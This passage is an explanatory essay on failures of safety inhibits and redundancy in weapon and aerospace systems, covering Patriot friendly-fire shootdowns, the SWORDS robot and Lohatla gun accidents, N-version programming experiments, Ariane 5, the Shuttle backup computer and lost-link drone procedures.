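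The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Its crew therefore had no wide view of the aircraft around them. The board thought such a view would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. The poor connection may also explain why the Mode 1 codes were missing.

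The crew had about one minute to decide. Their screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had little practice in spotting false alarms. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. They fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

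### How often to believe an alarm

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It judged the missile defence a substantial success because Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their areas, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. But it thought the system's largely automatic protocol, and the training of operators to trust its software, were poorly suited to a war in which, over 30 days, there were about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine ballistic missiles to engage.

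Suppose, for illustration, that Patriot had misclassified one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile. It would have reported 41 false missiles along with the nine real ones, so an operator who believed every alarm would have been wrong 82% of the time. In an attack with 900 real missiles, the same error rate would have made only about 4% of alarms false. Trusting the software is much more reasonable in the second case, which resembles the war its designers had prepared for.

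The actual error rate was far lower, at two aircraft in 41,000 flights. But the Defense Science Board pointed out that, with some 60 Patriot units in the field, there were probably millions of times when one could observe a friendly aircraft. Even a very rare fault would eventually lead to a shot.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley writes that they had Patriot units put their launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode. This was a simple inhibit, since the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. But nothing else blocked an automatic shot, so returning a launcher to ready during an alarm amounted to an order to fire.

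Pilots already had little confidence in the batteries. On 25 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and hit it with a missile. No one was injured. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot, named avoiding Patriots among his top concerns in his last email home.

On 2 April, White was flying his F/A-18 back to its carrier from a mission over Iraq when Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to radar interference. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks, which *Machine Failing* calls "ghost tracks". According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries identified White's jet as an Iraqi missile. If the radars were interfering with each other, both reports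 had the same cause, so neither independently confirmed the other.

The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, he meant only to prepare for a shot, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired a PAC-3, a missile that switches on its own seeker as it nears a target and destroys the target by colliding with it. The seeker found White's jet instead of a ballistic missile.

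### What the changes cost

White's death led to a much stricter inhibit. The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for a battery to ask first, so Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came for it to shoot, so the war did not show how much harm the delay could do. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

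The Army also added oversight of each decision to fire and began training crews to question the system's classifications. The British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence was implementing these recommendations in 2004.

| Change | What it guards against | Cost in speed of response |
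|---|---|---|
| Launchers on standby | An automatic shot before anyone has looked again | Someone must return a launcher to ready before any shot |
| Air Force permission for every shot | A shot based only on the battery's own view | A request up the chain, often too slow for a ballistic missile |
| More oversight and questioning of classifications | Over-trust in the software | Checks use up part of a decision time of about a minute |
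| IFF check after take-off and full cockpit warnings | A dead transponder that nobody has noticed | None for the battery |

The British changes are the only ones in the table that do not slow the battery, because they correct bad input before it reaches the radar. The Defense Science Board also recommended repairing Mode 4, improving the links between air-defence systems, and setting safe corridors for returning aircraft. Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it properly. The board wanted operators to have more control, but accepted that heavy missile attacks would need the automatic design. Hawley similarly accepts that many missiles arriving together could overwhelm people trying to approve each shot.

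### Crew, software or design

The inquiries differed over how much to blame the crews. The British summary found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had complied with their rules of engagement, and Caplin (2004), the minister who presented it to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. The American investigation of White's death found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, NBC News reported, but the published summary did not explain how. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director for not stopping the missile after launch. White's father, a former combat pilot, did not hold the soldiers responsible, according to a newspaper report preserved in the AI Incident Database.

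Hawley thinks the reprimand was unwarranted because both crews did what the Army had trained them to do and the board judged the officer with hindsight. Training had consisted largely of rote drills, in which operators learned to complete a procedure but got little practice in questioning what they saw. The two findings on White's death can both be true, since an officer may unknowingly break a procedure when the order to prepare also makes the system fire.

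*Machine Failing* places the main fault earlier, in how the Army bought the software. Raytheon designed and built it in a fixed sequence and left most feedback from operators until the end, when major changes were expensive. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the problem nor included it in training. The article concedes that ghost tracks were harder to foresee. It also argues that more experienced crews probably would not have made much difference, because they too would have had very little time and information to decide whether to overrule the software.

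That doubt is only partly convincing in the case of the Tornado, where waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. But the Patriot crew could not know this, and if the missile had been real, waiting might have led to the loss of the radar and their own lives. They could refuse the shot, but they had no evidence that would have justified refusing it.

The crew's approval was one more inhibit in series with the software, but it was not independent, which is the strongest reason to call it nominal. The crew saw the computer's classification and the missing IFF reply, the same data that had led to the computer's error, so their approval reduced the risk much less than a separate check would have. Better training could have taught them how often such alarms are false, but they also needed a source of information outside the battery.

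The law already required what the military calls positive human control over such systems. This requirement was a forerunner of current American policy on autonomous weapons. Hawley complains that nobody clearly defined the term, and that developers could claim to have met the requirement with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

### Friendly fire from 2024 to 2026

Similar problems have appeared at sea. In December 2024, the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier *Harry S. Truman* and narrowly missed another. Both crew members of the downed jet survived. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found the incident entirely avoidable and pointed to a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. *Navy's Shocking Mistake* (Conservative Free Press), a partisan account that deserves some caution,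 adds that the ship's IFF was badly degraded and that the crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles. Because people decided to fire, the case is evidence about people relying on faulty equipment more than about automatic firing.

*Gettysburg* uses Aegis, the combat system that the USS *Vincennes* was using when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In one reconstruction described in *Machine Failing*, Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new track number. By the time the crew asked about the old number, the computer had matched it to an American aircraft landing on a carrier elsewhere. This would explain why several crew members reported that the airliner was descending. This mix-up is a real counterpart to the imaginary frigate's swapped radar tracks, although investigators have also suggested that the crew misread range as altitude.

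A larger loss in 2026 does not seem to have involved automated air defence. During the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E jets on the morning of 2 March, local time, and all six crew members ejected safely. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* cites sources who said that a Kuwaiti fighter had fired. The American military's first statement, quoted in JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in 'apparent friendly fire,' American military says*, attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", a phrase that suggests missile batteries on the ground. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that the Congressional Research Service lists all three as friendly-fire losses.

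Less than a day earlier, an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. An Army review described in The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) found that neither radar nor any other defence had detected it. This was a missed target rather than a shot wrongly blocked by a safeguard, because the defences had no detected target to fire at. About 20 minutes before the drone hit, loudspeakers had announced an all-clear, and the soldiers had taken off their helmets.

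## Guns that moved or fired uncommanded: SWORDS and Lohatla

The Patriots that shot down friendly aircraft followed the commands they received. A gun can also turn or fire because a wire, gear or motor has broken, whatever its computer or crew has commanded. Two well-known cases involve an American ground robot and a South African anti-aircraft gun. Neither was choosing its own targets at the time, but an autonomous gun needs the same kinds of motors, wiring and trigger, which can break in the same ways.

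### The robot that supposedly turned on its crew

SWORDS was a small tracked robot with a machine gun. The company Foster-Miller built it by fitting a remotely operated gun mount to its Talon robot, as described in slides from NDIA, an American defence industry association. A soldier drove, aimed and fired it by remote control from up to half a mile away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*. The Army planned to send 18 to Iraq in 2005 but sent only three, in 2007.

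In April 2008 Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat systems, said at a robotics conference that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move". Reports soon followed that the Army was withdrawing the SWORDS robots. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) joked about a robot rebellion and claimed that the machines had turned on their masters almost as soon as they reached Iraq.

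Most of this was wrong. In Danger Room's *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded* (2008), Fahey confirmed that the robots were still deployed and that none had fired when it wasn't supposed to. Cynthia Black, a Foster-Miller spokesperson, called the story an urban legend. She said there had been three uncommanded movements, all before the robot received its safety certification in 2006, and so before any SWORDS went to Iraq. Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq* lists the causes she gave: a loose wire, a broken solder joint, and a burnt-out motor that let a robot slide backwards down a hill.

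Black had an interest in defending her company's product, and some details remain unclear. National Defense's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* reports that Fahey said the turret had moved without a command and that "everybody lost confidence in it". In another story, a robot moved by itself at a demonstration for Army officers shortly before the deployment, which is hard to reconcile with Black's dates. But the claim that a robot aimed at its own side seems to be based on Fahey's remark, and he said only that the gun moved.

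The exact steps for arming the gun are unconfirmed, but firing required a command from the operator. What went wrong in the three incidents never activated the trigger.

A loose wire can start a motor instead of stopping it. The reports do not explain how this happened on SWORDS, but in one common arrangement the voltage on a wire controls which way a motor turns. A middle voltage means stop, a higher one means right and a lower one means left. If the wire comes loose, the voltage can drift away from the middle, and the motor turns. A broken wire from a position sensor can have a similar effect, because the motor keeps running until it receives a signal that the gun has reached the intended position.

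Foster-Miller responded by duplicating the wiring so that one broken wire would not interrupt the signal. Both wires can still fail together, for example if they run through the same plug and it comes loose. Duplication also hides the first break, since the robot works normally on the remaining wire. A technician has to test each wire separately to find out whether there is still a backup. The extra wire weighs little, so this testing is most of the added burden.

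The robot on the hill needed a brake that a spring closes when power fails, and duplicated wiring would not have helped it. Such a brake adds weight, and it also holds a robot in place when its motor burns out under fire and its crew wants to push it to safety.

The Army added a cruder restriction in Iraq. *Gun-toting robots*, a magazine article, reports that soldiers placed the three robots behind sandbags and had orders to keep them in fixed positions, partly because of "involuntary movements". This kept the robots from rolling into anyone, but it also made their tracks useless. One person interviewed by National Defense asked why the Army didn't just put the gun on a tripod. The Army had wanted 80 more armed robots, but nobody built them.

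### The Sergeant York and the latrine

In another popular story, the M247 Sergeant York, a computer-controlled anti-aircraft tank that the United States cancelled in 1985, ignored a target drone and locked on to the fan of a nearby latrine. Today I Found Out's *Forgotten History* (2017) says the gun marked the fan as a slow, low-priority target, whereas BBC's *Robot tanks* says it attacked a portable toilet and once aimed at a stand full of generals. No test report supports these retellings, so they are best treated as anecdotes, but the gun did have serious documented problems. GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983) found that the prototype delivered for testing was unacceptable. A year later, the gun met 18 of 26 contract specifications by the contractor's count, and GAO listed target classification with the search radar among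 the open problems. The Pentagon's test office later judged the gun's reliability inadequate, according to Defense Media Network. A gun with unsolved classification problems could plausibly have done something like what the stories describe.

### Nine deaths at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, soldiers of a South African air-defence regiment were practising with eight 35 mm guns at the Army's training centre at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. The guns were Oerlikon Mark Vs, each with two barrels and a crew of four. They stood in a line, 20 metres apart, and faced ground targets 1,500 to 2,000 metres away. It was the battery's first day with live ammunition.

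Defence minister M Lekota described the accident to parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007). The gun at the right-hand end of the line had a routine stoppage, and technicians repaired it while the other guns kept firing. When its crew started firing again, the gun swung all the way to the left, pointing along the line, and one barrel fired a short burst. The shells hit the next gun and killed or injured soldiers at the guns beyond it. Nine people died and 15 were injured.

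The first newspaper reports were much more dramatic. In *9 killed in army horror* (2007), Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis described a gun that spun through 360 degrees and fired hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty. They wrote that an officer tried to shut it down but could not because a "computer gremlin" had taken over. Lekota instead spoke of 15 to 20 shots in less than a second. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) gave the time as an eighth of a second, and Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) gave eight shells in two seconds.

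None of the last three figures fits the gun's rate of fire. One barrel fires about 550 rounds a minute, or roughly nine a second. At that rate, 15 to 20 shots would take about one and a half to two seconds, and eight shots would take less than one. In an eighth of a second, the barrel could fire only one or two. By any of these counts, the burst ended before most people could have reached a switch.

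### What the inquiry found

A military board of inquiry led by a retired major general, Johan Jooste, blamed a mechanical failure. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports that the connection between a selector lever and the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun from side to side, had broken. The lever belonged to the "hand-motor actuator", which suggests that it switched the gun between turning by hand and turning by motor. The board also found that ten of the Army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins (cut through by sideways force). A similar pin had failed on a gun in another country. The manufacturer had not told South Africa about that failure, how to correct the problem, or what maintenance the pins needed.

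This finding does not establish what turned the gun. If the break left the motor connected when the crew thought they had disconnected it, the motor could have swung the gun. If the break freed the gun from its gears, recoil could have pushed it round, because a single barrel sits to one side of the pivot. Cutting power to the motor would stop only a motor-driven swing, while a steel stop would block either kind.

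The finding also does not explain why the clamp did not hold the barrel still. Lekota told parliament that the guns were in manual mode, in which the crew aims the gun and then clamps the barrel in position. The published findings do not establish whether the clamp broke or someone had released it for the repair and not closed it again.

Richard Young, the head of a defence electronics company that had worked on upgrades to South African air defences in the mid-1990s, instead suspected bad software, rushed modifications and missing safety interlocks. He told ITWeb that he had seen one of these guns go out of control several times in firing trials. The testers strung a rope between two steel poles to stop it swinging, but the gun knocked the poles down. Young had heard that the manufacturer, Oerlikon, had warned that the gun was not designed for fully automatic control. South Africa automated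 it anyway, and did so without Oerlikon's help because of the arms embargo.

Young's account of the trials deserves to be taken seriously, but he did not see the accident, and the military and police inquiries both rejected software as the cause. Manual mode also counts against a software fault, since the computer should not have been steering the gun. Modification is harder to rule out as a cause. Engineering News' *SA air defence artillery to be upgraded by German group* confirms that the Army upgraded 48 older guns to the Mark V standard in 1990. But the pin failure abroad suggests a weakness in the gun itself, and Army Technology later described the cause as a design flaw.

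Both explanations involve maintenance. The gun had returned from repair moments earlier, although no published source connects the repair to the broken part. Two days before the accident, another battery had fired 500 to 800 rounds from each of its eight guns without trouble, so successful firing was poor evidence that the pins were sound.

After the inquiry, Young said he had information suggesting that the gun's end-stops, which physically limit how far it can turn, were not in place. He said they would also have disconnected the electrical and hydraulic systems. According to Engelbrecht, Young was sure there had been negligence, although the board and the police had found none. Pieter Groenewald, an opposition member of parliament, asked in Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report* why, if one safety pin had broken, the fixed pins that limit the firing area had not stopped the gun.

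The answer might be in the board's full report, but the report appears never to have been published. In Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008), the minister's spokesperson called full publication unlikely, although the minister had promised parliament that nothing would be hidden. Lindiwe Sisulu, who became defence minister in 2009, told parliament that the report was complete. She said that because it was sensitive, the chief of the defence force would inform her of the findings in person if she asked. A conference poster by Kirsten (2008), *Accident investigation*, described how the technical committee investigated the shooting, but the public still has only the minister's summary of the findings.

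### Faults that code cannot reach

A command to turn a powered gun passes from the software through an amplifier, a motor or hydraulic valve, and gears to the mount. The software controls only its own output. If a switch in the amplifier burns out in the closed position, current keeps flowing to the motor even when the software's output is "stop". If a gear connection breaks, the gun can keep turning after the motor stops. Electrical contacts in the trigger can also weld together, which keeps the firing circuit closed whatever the software does.

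The software may not detect the fault. If the sensor that measures the gun's direction is on the motor shaft, and the connection between motor and gun breaks, the sensor will report that the gun is still while the barrel swings around. A second sensor on the mount would show the movement, but the software would still need a working way to stop it, such as a separate relay that cuts the power.

Keeping a person in charge of firing does not solve this problem either. A manager at the British defence company Qinetiq told the BBC, "We will never give software the capability to fire a weapon". At Lohatla, people decided to fire at valid targets, and the gun turned while they were firing.

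The limits on where the Lohatlha guns could point depended on the mode. In electric mode, a computer kept the barrel within preset boundaries and the crew left the clamp off. In manual mode, the crew relied on the clamp instead, so when it failed to hold the barrel, the computerised boundaries did not back it up.

A mechanical stop works in both modes. It is a solid block on the mount that the gun hits if it turns too far, and no electrical fault can move it. At Lohatla, stops set 10 degrees either side of straight ahead would have kept each gun from pointing at the next gun in line, which stood 90 degrees away. Each gun could still have covered a strip more than 500 metres wide at the nearest targets, so the stops would not have limited the practice shoot. In war, the same stops would leave an anti-aircraft gun only 20 of its 360 degrees, so crews would have to remove them or set them much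 wider. The stop and the mount also need extra metal to withstand the impact of a heavy turning gun.

A separate firing-power switch cuts power to the trigger at a point software can't control. If the operator leaves it open while a robot drives, a stray trigger signal can't fire the gun. A hand switch would not have helped at Lohatla, because the crew were firing and would have had it closed. They needed a switch that opened as the gun turned, like the metal cam on the imaginary frigate. Even that switch would have ended a burst only if the trigger was built to catch the mechanism when power failed, because the 35 mm gun uses gas from each shot to work the mechanism for the next. A firing-power switch adds little weight, but it takes time to close, and a dirty contact keeps the gun from firing.

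Inspection could have caught the broken pins before anyone fired. If the pins in the ten affected guns had already sheared, a technician who checked eight of the 48 guns at random would have had about an 87% chance of finding at least one of the ten. But someone had to know that the pins needed checking. As with the Patriot restarts, the people who operated the weapon lacked information that someone else had.

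Inspection reduces readiness because a gun cannot fire while it is disassembled. Inspecting each of the 48 guns for one day every three months would take up 192 gun-days a year. After the accident, the military stopped firing all its 35 mm anti-aircraft guns until it knew the cause, according to a parliamentary reply published by People's Assembly, a site that follows the South African parliament. Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007) reports that a soldiers' union wanted all such weapons out of service until independent experts had certified them. The halt was in force by early December 2007, and the guns were still out of use on 25 January 2008. The military lost about 2,400 gun-days in those seven weeks alone, as many as twelve years of quarterly inspections would take up.

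## The launch interceptor experiment: do backup programs fail together?

Foster-Miller could protect SWORDS against a broken wire by adding a second one, but a second copy of a program contains the same errors as the first. In the late 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which several teams (N of them) each write a program to the same specification. The programs run side by side on the same inputs, and a voter passes on the majority's answer. The computer scientists hoped that different people would make different mistakes, so two programs would almost never be wrong at once.

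Some advocates of using several separately written programs thought each one could be less reliable than a single program would need to be. One suggested buying the programs by mail order from hobbyists. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 used two different programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg. All of this assumed that separately written programs fail independently, which nobody had rigorously tested.

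### Twenty-seven programs

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, using a problem from an aerospace company. The program checks up to 100 radar echoes against 15 conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius, and determines whether to launch an interceptor at the object. The launch button is normally locked, and the program unlocks it only if all the relevant combinations of conditions hold. The program is therefore an inhibit, and an error in it can permit an unwarranted launch or block a necessary one.

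Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another and answered their questions by email. The specification had been used in an earlier experiment, which had exposed its ambiguities. Each program then had to pass 200 random test cases. Each program's set was different, because a common set might have removed the same fault from all of them.

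Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their output with that of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no results, the last of which was the launch decision. A program failed a case if any of the 241 was wrong or if it crashed, so a failure did not always mean a wrong launch decision. They estimated that a million unusual radar events would correspond to about 20 years of real use.

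The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. The average program failed about 700 times in the million cases, and the worst failed 9,656 times, just over half of all the failures in the experiment.

But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together. Exactly two failed in 551 of these, and in two cases eight of the 27 failed. To find out how many joint failures chance would produce, Knight and Leveson started from each program's own failure rate, *p*₁ to *p*₂₇. If failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given case is

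*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇)

A similar sum gives *P*₁, the chance that exactly one fails. The chance that more than one fails is then 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁, or about 127 cases in a million. The actual count was ten times as high, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. An excess of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

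Voting still helped, because about four-fifths of all the failures happened when no other program failed. In groups of three, a majority failed in about 40 cases in a million, compared with 700 for the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the figure for groups of three would have been about one in a million, so a designer who assumed independence would have overestimated how safe the extra programs made the system.

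The researchers found 45 faults, and about half involved two or more programs. One programmer typed the wrong letter in a list of coordinates, which caused 1,297 failures, all in that program. The shared faults were subtler. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is mathematically correct, but because computers round numbers, it can give the wrong answer in borderline cases. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, but they allowed only for an angle of zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

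### The objections

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment for several years. They mainly complained that the students who wrote the programs had worked casually, with no prescribed method and too little testing, so the experiment had not tested N-version programming. They also said that the problem was too small to allow much variety between programs, and that their own experiments had given different results.

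Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) answers these points one at a time, in evident anger. The supposedly casual programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% for the programs in an earlier UCLA experiment. The UCLA experiment may have used harder inputs, however. The critics' latest experiment used a 64-page specification that prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left its programmers less room to differ. Its published reports counted identical faults but did not test whether programs failed on the same inputs. Counting identical faults is not enough, because different mistakes can make two programs fail on the same input.

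The best support for the reply is a second experiment, led by David Eckhardt of NASA and reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. It tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also found that the programs did not fail independently. The programs were developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part in the experiment.

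Another critic, Mark Joseph, objected to the definition of failure. He argued that if two of three programs give different wrong answers, the voter finds no majority and passes on no wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that by this standard, a program that always stops without an answer would be perfectly reliable. Joseph's standard suits the Swedish railway, which turned its signals red whenever its two programs disagreed, but not an interceptor that has to stop a missile. His argument also doesn't apply when the only output is "launch" or "don't launch", because two programs that are both wrong must then give the same answer.

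The result may not hold for other programs or programmers. All the participants were students, the programs were a few hundred lines long, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had used. They thought professionals might do better or worse. One student with more than ten years' professional experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by another student who had none.

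### Some inputs are hard for everybody

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), Eckhardt and Lee had already explained how programmers who never meet can write programs that fail together. They considered everyone who might write a program to a given specification, and defined θ(*x*) as the share of those programmers whose programs would fail on input *x*. An easy input has a θ near zero, and an input that half the programmers would get wrong has a θ of 0.5.

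A program picked at random fails on a random input with a probability equal to the average of θ. Call this *p*. Two programs picked separately both fail on a particular input with probability θ(*x*)², so over all inputs they fail together with a probability equal to the average of θ². By the definition of variance,

average of θ² = *p*² + variance of θ

If the programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be *p*² alone, without the variance term. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, and otherwise it is positive. The rate of joint failures can therefore exceed the product of the separate failure rates even if the programmers don't copy one another or make the same mistake.

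Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard and each makes a program fail one time in ten, while the rest never cause a failure. Each program then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in 1,000. Two programs fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. Multiplying their separate failure rates would give one in a million, which is too low because the first program fails only on hard inputs, and on those the second fails one time in ten instead of one in 1,000. The joint failure rate is the same as if a tenth of each program's failures had a common cause, even though the programs may share no fault.

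If three such programs vote, a majority fails on about 280 inputs in a million, compared with three if their failures were independent. It would take 11 programs to get down to three in a million. In Eckhardt and Lee's own example, five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if failures were independent, but with coincident failures it takes 17. They had to invent the distribution of θ for this example because nobody had measured one.

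In the model, adding programs can also make a system worse. If more than half of all programmers would write a program that fails on a given input, adding programs to the vote makes a wrong majority on that input more likely. Voting reduces the average failure rate if no input has a θ above 0.5, but designers can't easily check that condition beforehand.

An enemy who learned to produce only hard inputs would raise these rates further. In the example, each program would then fail one time in 10, and two would fail together one time in 100. This is 10,000 times the rate that a designer who assumed independent failures would have calculated for ordinary use.

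Testing can't easily justify the assumption either. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could justify it at the very low failure rates life-critical systems need.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. It had two inertial reference systems, units that measure a rocket's angle and movement. One was active, and the other ran as a backup that the main computer would switch to if the active unit failed. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two had identical hardware and software.

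The software came from Ariane 4. Part of it aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, which had once been useful for restarting an interrupted countdown but served no purpose on Ariane 5. This part converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large. The backup shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke apart.

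The specification required a unit to shut down after any software exception, an error that interrupts a program. This fail-safe made sense for a random hardware fault, because the other unit would probably still be healthy, but here it shut down two healthy units. The board criticised the habit of assuming software is correct until someone shows it to be at fault, and recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates instead of stopping.

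A separately written program in the second unit might have saved the rocket. The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error but protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload. Another team might have protected the one that caused the failure. But that team would have worked from the same specification, which left out Ariane 5's trajectory and required the shutdown.

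### The Space Shuttle's fifth computer

The Space Shuttle had four computers running identical primary software so that it could survive hardware failures. NASA at first planned no backup, but concern grew that one software error could affect all four. According to NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System*, the solution was to load a fifth computer with independently written software that could continue an ascent or bring the vehicle home.

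*The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (Garman, 1981) describes how separate the backup was from the primary software. IBM wrote the primary software, and Rockwell was responsible for the backup, which had a different operating system. But the two used the same requirements, programming language, compiler and type of computer. The backup also relied on the primary software to fetch sensor readings. It ignored data that arrived at unexpected times, so that a faulty primary would not corrupt it. But if the readings stopped altogether, it could stay ready to take over only briefly. The astronauts therefore trained to decide quickly whether to switch to the backup, which they had to do by hand and could not undo.

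Because the primary and backup shared requirements and test data, both could make the same error. The developers saved money by checking the backup against results from the primary. Chevers, in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes*, recalls a test before the first flight in which the two agreed closely and both were wrong. The error would not have had a major effect on a flight, but the developers did more independent analysis afterwards.

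The backup also delayed the Shuttle's first launch. About 20 minutes before the planned launch on 10 April 1981, it could not synchronise with the primary software, and NASA postponed the flight by two days. A timing error in the primary caused the failure. A year earlier, programmers had lengthened a delay to fix another problem, which created a one-in-67 chance of the error each time the first computer was switched on. Restarting the computers cleared it. Chevers writes that the Shuttle could have flown safely with the error, so the backup had exposed a real fault, but the postponement was unnecessary. According to Garman, engineers still argued about whether the added complexity had made the Shuttle more reliable overall.

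The National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) notes that no crew had yet needed to switch to the backup. That is good evidence that the primary software was reliable, but little evidence of how the backup would have performed in an emergency, so flight experience did not settle the argument.

### What to separate

A backup can have its own computer, code, sensors or power supply, and each protects against different faults.

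| What the backup has of its own | What it can survive | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A computer running the same program | A burnt-out chip in the main computer | A programming error, as on Ariane 5 |
| Separately written code | One team's slip | A mistake in the specification, or an input that is hard for both teams |
| Sensors | A broken or drifting sensor | A decoy that fools both sets, or an error in shared code |
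| Power and cables | A short circuit or a cut cable | A fragment that cuts both routes, or a bad command that both systems obey |

The two Patriot failures show why designers have to choose among these. Another team might well have avoided the 1991 clock error by storing time differently. But separate code would probably not have saved the Tornado in 2003, because a second program with the same broad criteria for hostile missiles, and no IFF reply, would probably have classified the aircraft the same way.

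### Programs written by AI

Cost used to limit N-version programming, since N programs cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs cheap enough that people have started generating many versions from one specification.

Adding more versions does not remove the problem that Eckhardt and Lee described. If a misconception made 60% of AI-written versions give the wrong answer on some input, a majority vote of three versions would be wrong about 65% of the time on that input, and a vote of 101 about 98% of the time. Versions from a single model are also likely to resemble repeated attempts by one programmer more than the work of separate teams.

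Using models from different companies may help less than expected. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing independently among the three wrong options of a four-option question would match a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The study tested answers to questions rather than control programs, so the 60% figure can't be applied to a weapon's software. But it is a reason not to assume that a second model's program will fail independently of the first's.

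When programs are cheap to write, Knight and Leveson's measurement is also cheaper to repeat. A designer could generate hundreds of versions, run them on a million cases and have engineers study the inputs on which many versions disagree. This would not expose inputs on which every version makes the same mistake. To find those, the designer would still need a trusted source of correct answers, like the 28th program in the 1986 experiment.

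## Unmanned aircraft and boats that lose their control link

Designers of unmanned aircraft and boats have to decide in advance what the vehicle will do when it loses contact with its operator. It has no crew to switch to a backup by hand, as the Shuttle's astronauts could.

Operators steer unmanned aircraft and boats by radio, either directly or through a satellite. Hills, distance, a broken antenna, a crashed computer on the ground or enemy jamming can cut the link. The machine usually cannot distinguish these causes, because it detects only that valid messages have stopped arriving. When they have been absent for a set time, a timer starts the lost-link procedure. A short timer interrupts the mission at every brief dropout, while a long one lets the machine travel further with nobody in control. A boat moving at 22 knots covers about 340 metres in 30 seconds.

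When an unmanned aircraft or boat loses its control link, the procedure usually destroys it, sends it home or stops it. Each of these responses can be the safest or the most dangerous, depending on where the machine is. Some attack drones in Ukraine instead carry on to the target.

### Destroying the machine

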